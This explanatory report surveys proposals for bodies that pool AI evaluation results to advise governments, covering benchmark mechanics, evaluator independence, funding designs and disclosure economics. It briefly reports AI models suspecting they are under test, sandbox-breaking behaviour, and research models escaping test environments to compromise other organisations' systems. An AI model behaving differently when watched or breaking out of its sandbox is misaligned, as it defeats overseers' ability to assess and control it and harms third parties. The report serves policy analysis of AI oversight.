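# Standing bodies that pool AI evaluation results to advise policymakers

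## What a pooling body does and how it gets its data

A pooling body is a permanent organisation that collects the results of tests on artificial intelligence (AI) systems from several companies and compares or combines them, usually to advise a government. The companies are AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most advanced models. These structured tests, called evaluations, examine what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The tester typically gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses.

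Developers run most of these tests on their own models, and outside testers often work on terms set by the developer. A pooling body therefore starts with results produced by others, often by those with a commercial interest. How trustworthy those results are depends on how they were produced, which is easiest to see by following one result from beginning to end.

### One test, from task to sentence

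Terminal-Bench is a public test of whether a model can get work done by typing commands into a computer. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a sealed software environment, a reference solution showing one valid approach, and a set of automatic checks on the result. The first release launched with 80 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2025), including an easy one that required the model to use an unfamiliar encryption command. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks and leans towards research problems such as physics simulation and formal proof.

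Testers run a language model inside a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budget that let it act. Anthropic used its own coding program, Claude Code, as the harness for Claude 5.1 and set the model to maximum thinking effort. It reported the results in its *System Card* (2026), the kind of document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic released the model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 passed 60.9% of its 660 attempts, at ten per task, and Fable 5.1 passed 55.8%, at fifteen per task. The underlying model is identical, so the five-point gap presumably comes from Fable's extra safeguards, which block some kinds of work. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so some of the gap could also be chance.

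The report's summaries give less detail. In the summary table, Anthropic rounds the result to 56%, with 61% in brackets, beside 42% for the previous public model and 37% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI figure came from a public leaderboard, whose testers had run the model in OpenAI's own harness. The executive summary reduces the result to a clause about "the largest gains in terminal-based scientific and engineering work". That clause is true, but an official cannot tell from it which harness Anthropic used or which safeguards were switched on.

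Other reasonable choices would have given a different number. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a report by an outside testing firm, the public model scores either 85.0% or 79.0% on an older version of Terminal-Bench. The higher figure includes tasks that another Claude model completed after Fable's safeguards blocked them. Not counting such completions lowers the score on SRE Bench, another test in the report, from 22.9% to 10.7%. Tests also change between versions. For version 4.0, the makers of Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks, including two that the latest models solved every time, and repaired 19 others.

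This is an easy case, because a program can check whether the work succeeded. A safety evaluation might test how a model handles a question about drug doses, and somebody has to decide what the right response was. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Models may also notice that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newer 5.2 models said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

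### Who does the testing

Testing is first-party when a developer tests its own model and third-party when an outside organisation does it. Anthropic ran most of the 5.1 evaluations in-house, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes similar internal set-ups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Third-party testers include nonprofits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both of which tested the 5.2 model before release. OpenAI also counts as third-party work outside reviews of its methods and sessions in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own field, though these may not produce results that can be pooled.

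In late September 2026, Huo Jingnan reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that no standard governs how evaluators deal with developers or what their reports must include. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release, but got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a nonprofit and favours legal mandates for outside testing, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

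Most of the people NPR spoke to would gain from longer and deeper access, which is a reason for slight caution about their complaints, though SecureBio's figures are specific enough to check. Their independence is also a matter of degree. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators will have employee-like access inside Anthropic, also has a business relationship with the company to promote its AI tools to other businesses.

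### How pooling differs from auditing, joint tests, ranking and regulation

An auditor examines one company in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of audit as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with secure access to confidential information. A pooling body works across companies, typically to compare them or find out whether a problem is spreading among them. The two roles can overlap in practice, since an auditor with several clients will notice patterns, which Brundage and colleagues list among the benefits of auditing. (Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or promote audits, so they have a stake in the market they describe.) But an auditor's conclusions concern the client, and the job doesn't require it to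 keep results from different clients in comparable form.

A joint test ends when the testers publish. The American and British government institutes, for example, released a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, according to the FedScoop article *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Even an excellent joint test can leave nobody responsible for making the next model's results comparable.

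Leaderboards look the most like pooling bodies. Artificial Analysis, for instance, publishes Terminal-Bench 4.0 results for many models and plots them against cost and speed, which helps customers choose a product. But a government adviser needs somebody to work out whether a gap between two models is real, what caused it and whether it calls for a response, which a ranking does not do.

A purely advisory pooling body can ask, report and recommend, but unlike a regulator, it cannot order a company to hand over records or change what it does. This limits its work, because a developer can decline any request it dislikes. Independent verification organisations, the licensed outside checkers that some campaigners want legislators to create, would be closer to auditors.

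### What a body can collect, and what the developer still controls

The easiest material to get is what developers and evaluators have already published, which a body can start using immediately without anyone's permission. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, has used such material to compare developers on whether outsiders test their models before release, covering eight models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. The weakness is that the developer has already decided which tests to run, which results to publish and how much to explain, so a comparison may end up measuring how much each company writes. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely lets a reader tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, complains that many firms do not release enough even for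 policymakers to understand what the firms evaluated.

Developers can also send a body their total scores, including unpublished ones. This widens the pool, but the developer still chooses the tests, the harness and which scores to send. For example, FedScoop reported that under an arrangement the US institute made with Scale AI in early 2025, a developer could test its model once and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes. Scale AI, which earns most of its income from supplying training data to AI companies, presented this option as a benefit. However, the pooled data would be incomplete, and the body would not know how many developers had withheld results after seeing them.

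Item-level data record how a model did on each task, which lets a body check a total score. Anthropic's card reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, with a standard error roughly double that of the related Terminal-Bench 4.0, although the number of attempts was similar. Anthropic could explain the larger error only because it had the results for each task. For about two-thirds of the tasks, any given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from which tasks were in the set, and running them again would have done little to reduce it.

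NIST, the US standards agency, did this kind of analysis across 22 models and three common tests. Its statistical method treats a test's questions as a sample from a larger stock of similar questions, and estimates how a model would do on the ones it has not seen. NIST also used the analysis to estimate how hard each question was and where the variation in scores came from. Even when a developer shares item-level data, it still decides which runs to hand over. Some of the content is also dangerous to circulate. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to keep questions about weapons or cyberattacks out of public reports, but allows vetted recipients such as governments to see more under controls. A pooling body could plausibly count as such a recipient, but someone would have to approve its access.

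Finally, a body can obtain access to the models and test them itself. It then picks the tests and the harness, which removes the largest source of doubt, but developers still have some influence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry association, describes outside assessment as something developers may arrange at the times and depths most likely to produce a useful signal, which lets them judge what is useful. Developers also choose which version is tested. The commentator Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noted that METR had tested an early relative of the released 5.2 model that was fairly close to it but stronger at AI research. Developers can also influence publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before anyone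 publishes them. Such a delay is sensible for an unrepaired security hole but would be harder to justify for an unflattering comparison with a rival.

A body can avoid some of these constraints by waiting until a model is on sale and buying access like any customer. Vals AI, for example, published its Fable 5.1 results on the day of the model's release. But by then the public has the model too, and the safeguards stay on, so the tester learns less about what the model could do without them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post from May 2026, suggests letting the outside tester run each model twice, once in the company's preferred harness and once in a standard one, and report both results. Under that proposal, the developer would still tell the tester which evaluations it wanted.

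### Why governments want a pool

Officials cannot see what happens inside AI companies. *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article by Holz in *Science*, describes a case from 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered it or verified the account.

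Published reports are hard to compare. In an example from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. This uncertainty remains even when both models get the same questions and both developers report honestly. In real system cards, the questions also differ. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in one physics test, and left 34 of 200 tasks out of a programming test because the reference program itself did badly on the checks. Both changes look defensible, but a rival's score on the original version is no longer comparable with Anthropic's. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said in early 2026 that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A body with item-level data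 from several developers could at least limit the comparison to the tasks they had in common.

Other risks span the whole industry. Each of the three companies in Holz's example can investigate its own incident, but none has the others' records, so none can tell whether the incidents share a cause, and no company is responsible for finding out. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that without shared assessment, systemic risk is hard to detect until something fails.

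The supply of outside assessments is likely to grow. NPR reported that the heads of six companies had signed a document with President Trump that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. If each company engages its own, governments will have more reports to read, each still covering one company, which strengthens the case for a body that pools them. The value of such a body depends on two empirical questions: whether the pooled data are sound when the companies under study supply so much of them, and, if they are, whether any government or developer acts on advice they are not obliged to follow.

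## Proposals for shared evaluation institutions

Since 2023, academics, think tanks and AI executives have proposed several permanent institutions for AI evaluation. Some would pool evaluation results, while others would only pool money or assign evaluators to companies. The proposals also differ in who supplies the data, who pays, who chooses the evaluator, who sees the results, and what the body can do if a developer refuses to cooperate.

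### A crash-test institute for AI

The simplest way to get comparable results is for one organisation to run the same tests on every developer's models. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposed such a body, modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States.

Insurers founded the IIHS in 1959 and still fund it. It publishes ratings that ordinary buyers can understand, and Frazier reports that the ratings have changed what people buy and how manufacturers design cars. The institute revises its tests, for instance when manufacturers learn to build cars that do well in the current frontal crash test. It also checks manufacturers' claims. When they advertised their 1972 models as safer than earlier ones, the institute put old and new cars through the same tests and found that the new ones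 cost more to repair.

Frazier's consortium would develop tests for AI models, track the effects of AI on society, and share its findings with regulators and the public. It could be public, private or a mixture. It could be funded by AI insurers, if such a market develops, by a trust set up by the largest developers, or through the Federal Reserve, which would keep it out of annual budget fights in Congress. Frazier gives the consortium no power to make developers hand anything over.

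That omission matters more for AI than for cars. Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it without asking the manufacturer, but an AI tester needs the developer's cooperation to examine anything beyond the public model. The funding model also fits AI less well. Insurers lose money when cars are dangerous, so they have a reason to pay for strict tests, whereas developers who paid into a trust would be funding tests that might embarrass them. Frazier also concedes that crashes are immediate and visible, while some harms from AI could take decades to develop. Researchers can check a car's rating against real crashes, but many AI risks have no such record yet, so a bad test could stay in use for a long time.

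### A consortium of developers and evaluators

Frazier also co-wrote a more ambitious plan, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It proposed an organisation that both developers and third-party evaluators would join, and that would set standards and advise regulators.

Proponents of shared evaluation institutions worry mainly about a race to the bottom among evaluators. If the law requires an evaluation before release but lets each developer choose its evaluator, an evaluator with low standards gets more clients because it is less trouble to deal with and provides the same approval. Over time, the worst evaluators could take over the market.

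To prevent this, the consortium would assign evaluations itself. A developer would apply to it before training a large model, and the consortium would decide, mainly from the computing power involved, whether the model was advanced enough to need the most cautious treatment. It would then divide the evaluation among organisations accredited for particular risks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Each would write a report and recommend approving or rejecting the model. The consortium would also set the prices of evaluations, so that no important risk went untested because the work paid badly. Setting prices might require an exemption from US antitrust law. If an evaluator found a dangerous new capability, the consortium would quickly tell other evaluators and developers, and could coordinate a joint response such as a pause in training.

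This warning system would pool alarming findings rather than full records. The plan is less developed on funding and on developers who refuse to take part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider developer fees, government subsidies, and a formula like the one at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where richer member states pay more but each has one vote, without choosing among them. They list weak enforcement among the ways the plan could fail. A developer that refused to take part would go without the consortium's approval, which would matter only if governments required it.

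One author worked at Apollo Research, which the paper lists as an evaluator and which could presumably apply for accreditation. The plan might also limit the number of certificates for each kind of risk, to make evaluators compete for them. Certificate holders would then face fewer rivals, so established evaluators have some reason to favor this design.

### An expert panel

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for an international expert panel to inform policymakers and the public. The group behind it included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The usual model for such a panel is the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts collect, check and summarise published research but do no research of their own for it. An expert panel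 on AI would likewise run no tests itself. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced after that year's UK AI safety summit that like-minded governments had agreed to set up such an advisory panel.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) examined a similar idea in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and were lukewarm about it. The IPCC assessment they cite had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was far thinner, so a panel would have less to summarise. Without an established science, its experts would also find it harder to resist governments that wanted a particular conclusion. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, suggest that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with AI better.

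A panel modeled on the IPCC would also be limited to published material, with no obvious way to get item-level data. It would therefore require very little from developers, which may be partly why some of their executives like the idea.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea* opposes Schmidt's version, arguing that markets will handle AI better than state planners. The institute is a free-market advocacy group, and its argument is mostly about the regulation that might follow. It gives little reason to think governments would be better off without a summary of the evidence.

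### Paying evaluators from a common fund

More recent proposals focus on who pays. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels the paper cites ($19 billion to $100 billion). This is in the same range as what large listed American companies pay their financial auditors.

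An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would stop working with a company after a set period, so that they don't become dependent on it, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference. But joining would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, recruit the founding members and provide the first money. They leave open who would see the assessments.

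In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh made a similar case for the United States in a Federation of American Scientists memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*. Their federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign auditors to audits. Because developers would not pick their own auditors, auditors could no longer win work by being lenient. Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to act partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in their view, made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. Since the fees are opt-in, a developer that disliked the arrangement could presumably stay out. None of the memo's four recommendations is to compare or combine the auditors' findings.

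Developers have their own ideas about funding. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a government regulator. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, responded with a design that splits the work according to who should fund it:

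- Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- Developers would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering body such as MLCommons could maintain.
- Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the RAND Corporation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would conduct the evaluations.

Multi-year agreements would tie developers' funding to access, including access to models they use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The shared tools would help a pooling body considerably by making different evaluators' results comparable. However, a developer would still have to sign the agreement. Nguyen used to be the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, which fits their design's emphasis on classified findings and measurement.

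*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses independent verification organisations (IVOs), the licensed checkers that a few US states have begun to provide for in law. Under its proposal, developers would have to pay into a pooled fund in advance, and a fund administrator would choose the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing the fund.

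Evaluators would bid for the work by submitting a plan that names the version of the system, the methods, and the evidence they need. A committee would first check whether each plan was technically adequate and only then compare costs. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages, as the evaluator finished collecting data, delivered the evidence and submitted the final report.

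Kalkar and colleagues also have the most complete proposal for handling developers that refuse to share information. A developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the developer still didn't provide the evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

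Under the scheme, lawmakers and standards bodies would set rules but not run evaluations, a separate body would license the evaluators, and regulators and courts would decide what the findings meant for a product. Many of these bodies do not exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and each also works for a company in the field. Their organisations could therefore benefit from a compulsory fund that pays for evaluations and for developing new methods.

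### What each design would pool

| Proposal | Who supplies the data | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | If a developer refuses | What it pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking consortium (Frazier) | Mostly the body's own tests | Undecided: insurers, a developers' trust or the Federal Reserve | The body does its own testing | No power to compel | Results |
| International consortium (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Accredited evaluators and developers | Undecided | The consortium | It withholds approval | Warnings and lessons for standards |
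| Expert panel (Ho and colleagues) | Published research | Governments, on the IPCC model | Nobody, as it orders no tests | It can only point out the gap | Published findings |
| Assessment fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Assessors | Developers, voluntarily | The fund | No power to compel | Money |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Accredited auditors | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Fees are optional | Money |
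| Separated functions (Nguyen and colleagues) | Public-interest evaluators | Developers for tools, others for safety criteria | Not the developers | Contracts tie funding to access | Testing tools |
| Compulsory fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Licensed evaluators, with records from developers | Developers, by law | The fund administrator | Binding arbitration | Money and anonymised findings |

Frazier's consortium would do the most pooling, because one organisation would run the same tests on every model and publish the results. The assessment fund and the clearinghouse might well make each evaluation more trustworthy, but somebody else would have to collect and compare them.

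The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues falls somewhere in between because it limits who sees what. The developer and the licensing body would receive the full report, as would regulators or courts where a developer had to correct something. Policymakers would get anonymous summaries of many evaluations, covering topics such as common failures and how well the measurement tools worked. An official could learn from these that a failure is widespread, but not which developers have the problem or whose model is worst. The restriction protects trade secrets and may make developers more willing to cooperate, but it also rules out much of what governments want a pool for. Nguyen and colleagues would release somewhat more, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details about dangerous capabilities.

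The two consortium plans of 2023 would pool a fair amount but are vague about money and access. The later proposals have careful rules about money but do less with the results. The two approaches could be combined. A fund that pays evaluators could also require them to deposit item-level data in a common format, which a separate unit could use to compare developers. Kalkar and colleagues already set aside part of their fund for compiling aggregate findings, so the extra cost might be modest. It would be harder to get developers to accept that officials could see their names.

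### What makes an evaluator independent

Neutral assignment achieves little if the evaluators on the list depend on the developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, wrote the AEF-1 standard to set minimum conditions for independence, covering access, pay and recusal.

The most precise rule, on recusal, is that people should not evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family members own shares. Besides the model's answers, an evaluator may need access to information such as the model's internal states while it works and the developer's own test records. Evaluators' pay should not depend on the result, and Kalkar and colleagues would give them no bonus either for a favourable conclusion or for finding more failures.

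AVERI, an audit institute led by Miles Brundage, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but audits then need other funding, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

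Many evaluators move in the same circles as developers' staff and think about AI risks in similar ways, so they may overlook the same problems. These ties are harder to deal with than more direct ones because a recusal rule can't do much about them. Kalkar and colleagues list ideological conflicts among the questions that still need research.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the science is too immature to support advice. Nguyen and colleagues favour a new body but acknowledge that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models become too capable for the tests, reports leave out uncertainty, and developers change their systems after the evaluation. A pooling body might therefore collect many weak results and make them look official.

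They reply that the body should call its early findings provisional, and should certify a company's testing and monitoring processes rather than one model's score on one date. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as methods improve and have evaluators say when no reliable method exists. This seems good enough for a body that only gives advice, because a government can benefit from learning that three developers' models fail in the same way even if the test is imperfect. The reply is less convincing for the international consortium, whose evaluators would have to recommend approving or rejecting each model. Pooled item-level data would also help researchers find out which tests disagree and why.

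Capture is a bigger worry, particularly for a body with developers as members. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that their own consortium could turn into a lobbying group. Developers might join only to steer evaluation towards their interests, or to learn from others while contributing little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest giving members with a conflict of interest a passive role, excluding them from decisions and from writing standards. Developers would then have no vote, but they would still control the models and employ many of the experts. FINRA relies on a board with more public members than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues report continuing concern that the public members acquire conflicts of interest too.

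Stopping developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators looks more promising than restructuring a board. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. A common fund removes that option, and in a field experiment in Gujarat, India, a similar arrangement made pollution audits more accurate. But a fund alone cannot give evaluators better access, so Kalkar and colleagues add an arbitrator, and Nguyen and colleagues tie the money to access.

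Pooling also creates a security problem. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and some of its findings would be dangerous in themselves. Their tiers of disclosure limit who can read which information, but someone still has to store all of it. A body could reduce this risk by holding only results and leaving the models with the developers, but it would then depend more on the developers' honesty.

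A more radical objection is that evaluation lends legitimacy to unsafe development. Some campaigners against superintelligence argue that testing for dangerous capabilities makes sense only if a law stops companies from going ahead when the tests find them. Without such a law, they say, evaluation leaves outsiders to prove that a system is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe, and the company can point to its respected evaluators and carry on. Abdu and Jacobs argue in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* that policymakers refer to evaluations, which are a tool for developing AI, as though they were standards, which experts agree on after deliberation. A test that one company designed can therefore gain public authority without anyone having debated it.

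Defenders of evaluation reply that lawmakers find it easier to require outside testing when competent testers already exist. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lends this some support. According to MINT Research, the code requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Evaluation and regulation can therefore support each other, and the claim that one simply crowds out the other looks too strong.

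The reply does not address false reassurance, though. Even if an evaluator states clearly that it has not judged a system to be safe, the developer can leave that out of its announcement. How much this matters depends on the design. Approval from the international consortium would amount to a safety stamp, which companies would presumably advertise. Kalkar and colleagues instead treat findings as evidence for regulators and courts, restrict each one to the version and use that the evaluator tested, and require a public statement of its limits. A pooling body could adopt the same rules and publish the names of developers that refused to take part, which would make it harder for a company to gain credit from an evaluation it had mostly avoided.

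## What theory predicts when developers supply the data

Most of the proposed bodies would depend on what developers choose to share. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the early 1980s, usually with a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. Their best-known result is that, under the right conditions, sellers disclose what they know even when no law requires it, because silence would make them look worse than the truth.

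### How silence forces disclosure

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box of apples. The box could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but can be vague. If the seller says nothing, a careful buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". Likewise, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the lowest number that would make a vague statement true, the seller may as well give the exact number.

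The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose four developers have taken the same test and scored 90, 70, 50 and 20, and that officials know these four scores but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, officials treat each developer as if it had scored the average, 57.5. The developer with 90 gains by publishing, and the average of the other three falls to about 47. Now the developer with 70 gains by publishing, and then the one with 50. Only the developer with 20 is left, so officials can infer its score even if it doesn't publish. Economists call this unravelling.

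In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. Neither proof relies on competition or reputation. Grossman's seller discloses everything even though he is a monopolist whom the buyer will never deal with again. If the argument carried over to AI, a pooling body would need hardly any power. It could ask every developer for its results and publish a list of the developers that didn't answer.

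### Where the argument fails for AI

The weakest premise is that officials know the developer has a result to report. Milgrom admits that the buyer must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside an AI company has a list of the tests it has run, so a developer with a bad result can act as if it had never run the test.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, compare this to a PhD student on the job market who says nothing about a paper. A journal may have rejected it or not yet replied, or the student may never have submitted it. Employers can't tell which, so a rejected student can pass for one who is still waiting. Earlier work by Dye and by Jung and Kwon showed that when outsiders can't tell whether someone has a result to disclose, unravelling stops partway, and bad results stay hidden while good ones are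 disclosed.

How many scores stay hidden depends on how likely developers are to have run the test. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and only half of developers have run the test. The silent group then includes untested models, which would average 50, as well as models with low scores. Officials who allow for both should value a silent developer's model at about 41, so any developer that scored below 41 does better by saying nothing. If officials know that 90% of developers have run the test, the cut-off drops to 24. At 100% it reaches zero and unravelling is complete. Finding out who has tested what would therefore make officials much better informed, even if they could not force anyone to publish a score.

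Another premise is that anyone can easily check a claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A Terminal-Bench score is closer to the diamond's weight, although checking it requires the same model version and harness, while a claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" is closer to the doctor's. When claims are hard to verify, Grossman suggests that a warranty can substitute for disclosure, because a seller who offers less than full cover reveals doubts about the product. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm, but this only works if somebody can trace the harm to the model and the developer can afford to pay, which seems unlikely for the worst risks.

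Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's observations, and the seller reports the best ones. A fully rational buyer isn't fooled, because they assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item included. An official reading the summary table of a system card should presumably do the same, but probably not many do. Experimenters, including Lane and Zhou (2022) in *Failure of Unravelling Theory*, have tested whether people are this sceptical.

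In the models, everyone also agrees which results are good. In practice, a high score on a hacking test may please customers and alarm a regulator, so a developer might advertise it to customers and hide it from the regulator. Disclosure itself has no drawbacks in the basic models, but a real developer may have honest reasons for silence, such as protecting trade secrets or not revealing an unrepaired security hole. Officials can infer less from silence when developers have more of these reasons.

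DeMarzo and colleagues model a seller who also chooses the test, which fits AI well. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller publishes the result. Sellers in this model prefer accurate tests that are likely to produce a result, which is good, but they also tend towards simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. A regulator can improve matters by setting a minimum standard. A monopoly certifier can also help to some extent by setting a higher bar, but its fees put some sellers off. Sellers who already have reason to think their product is good may choose harder tests to set themselves apart, so a developer's decision to volunteer for an unusually difficult evaluation is some evidence in its favour even before the result arrives.

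### When nobody can check the claim

In all these models the seller can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes them from a second family, often called cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything. In the classic treatment, *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's can still communicate, but only in broad categories.

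In a standard version of the model, a system's true safety lies anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer wants officials to act as though it were 10 points higher than it is. Officials can't trust exact claims, because they know a developer at 50 would say 60. The words "low" and "high" can still be credible. Suppose officials take "low" to mean 0 to 30 and "high" to mean 30 to 100, and act on the midpoints, 15 and 65. A developer at exactly 30 would like them to act on 40, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so it is indifferent between the two words. Developers below 30 prefer to say "low" and those above prefer "high", so everyone tells the truth. Officials couldn't trust reports on any finer scale. If developers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, officials would learn nothing even from "low" and "high".

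An advisory body that takes developers' descriptions on trust should therefore expect to learn roughly which category a model falls into, and less when the commercial stakes are high. Asking for more precise figures won't help. To learn more, the body needs claims it can check, or developers whose interests are closer to its own.

### Why more reports do not remove a shared bias

Pooling sounds as though it should improve accuracy, since averaging many measurements cancels out random errors. It does nothing about errors that all the measurements share. Suppose that each of *n* independent reports equals the truth plus a shared bias *b* and a random error with standard deviation *s*. The expected squared error of their average is

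b² + s²/n

Adding reports shrinks the second term but not the first. With a bias of 3 points and a random spread of 6, a single report is typically off by 6.7 points, an average of nine by 3.6, and an average of 100 by 3.1. The bigger pool also gives false confidence. With 100 reports, the usual 95% confidence interval extends only about 1.2 points either side of the average, but the average is about 3 points off, so the interval will usually miss the true value.

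Safety results from every AI developer could share a favourable bias, because models may suspect they are being tested and evaluators may think alike. The reports may also not be independent. When several developers use the same 66 tasks, an unrepresentative selection affects all their results, so ten reports may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

Bias in the scores developers report distorts comparisons between developers less than it distorts the scores themselves. If every score is 3 points too high, the gap between two developers' scores is still correct. A pooling body might therefore be right that one model is safer than another but wrong about whether either is safe enough.

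### The best of ten runs

A developer can also bias its results without falsifying anything, by choosing which ones to report. Suppose a model's true score is 60 and its measured scores are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 3. If the developer does ten equally valid runs and reports only the highest score, that score will average about 64.6, which is 4.6 points too high.

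A weaker model with a true score of 58 would average about 62.6 on its best of ten runs, so roughly three times in four it would outrank a model with a true score of 60 whose developer ran the test once and reported the result. The ranking then reflects how each company reports its results more than how good its model is.

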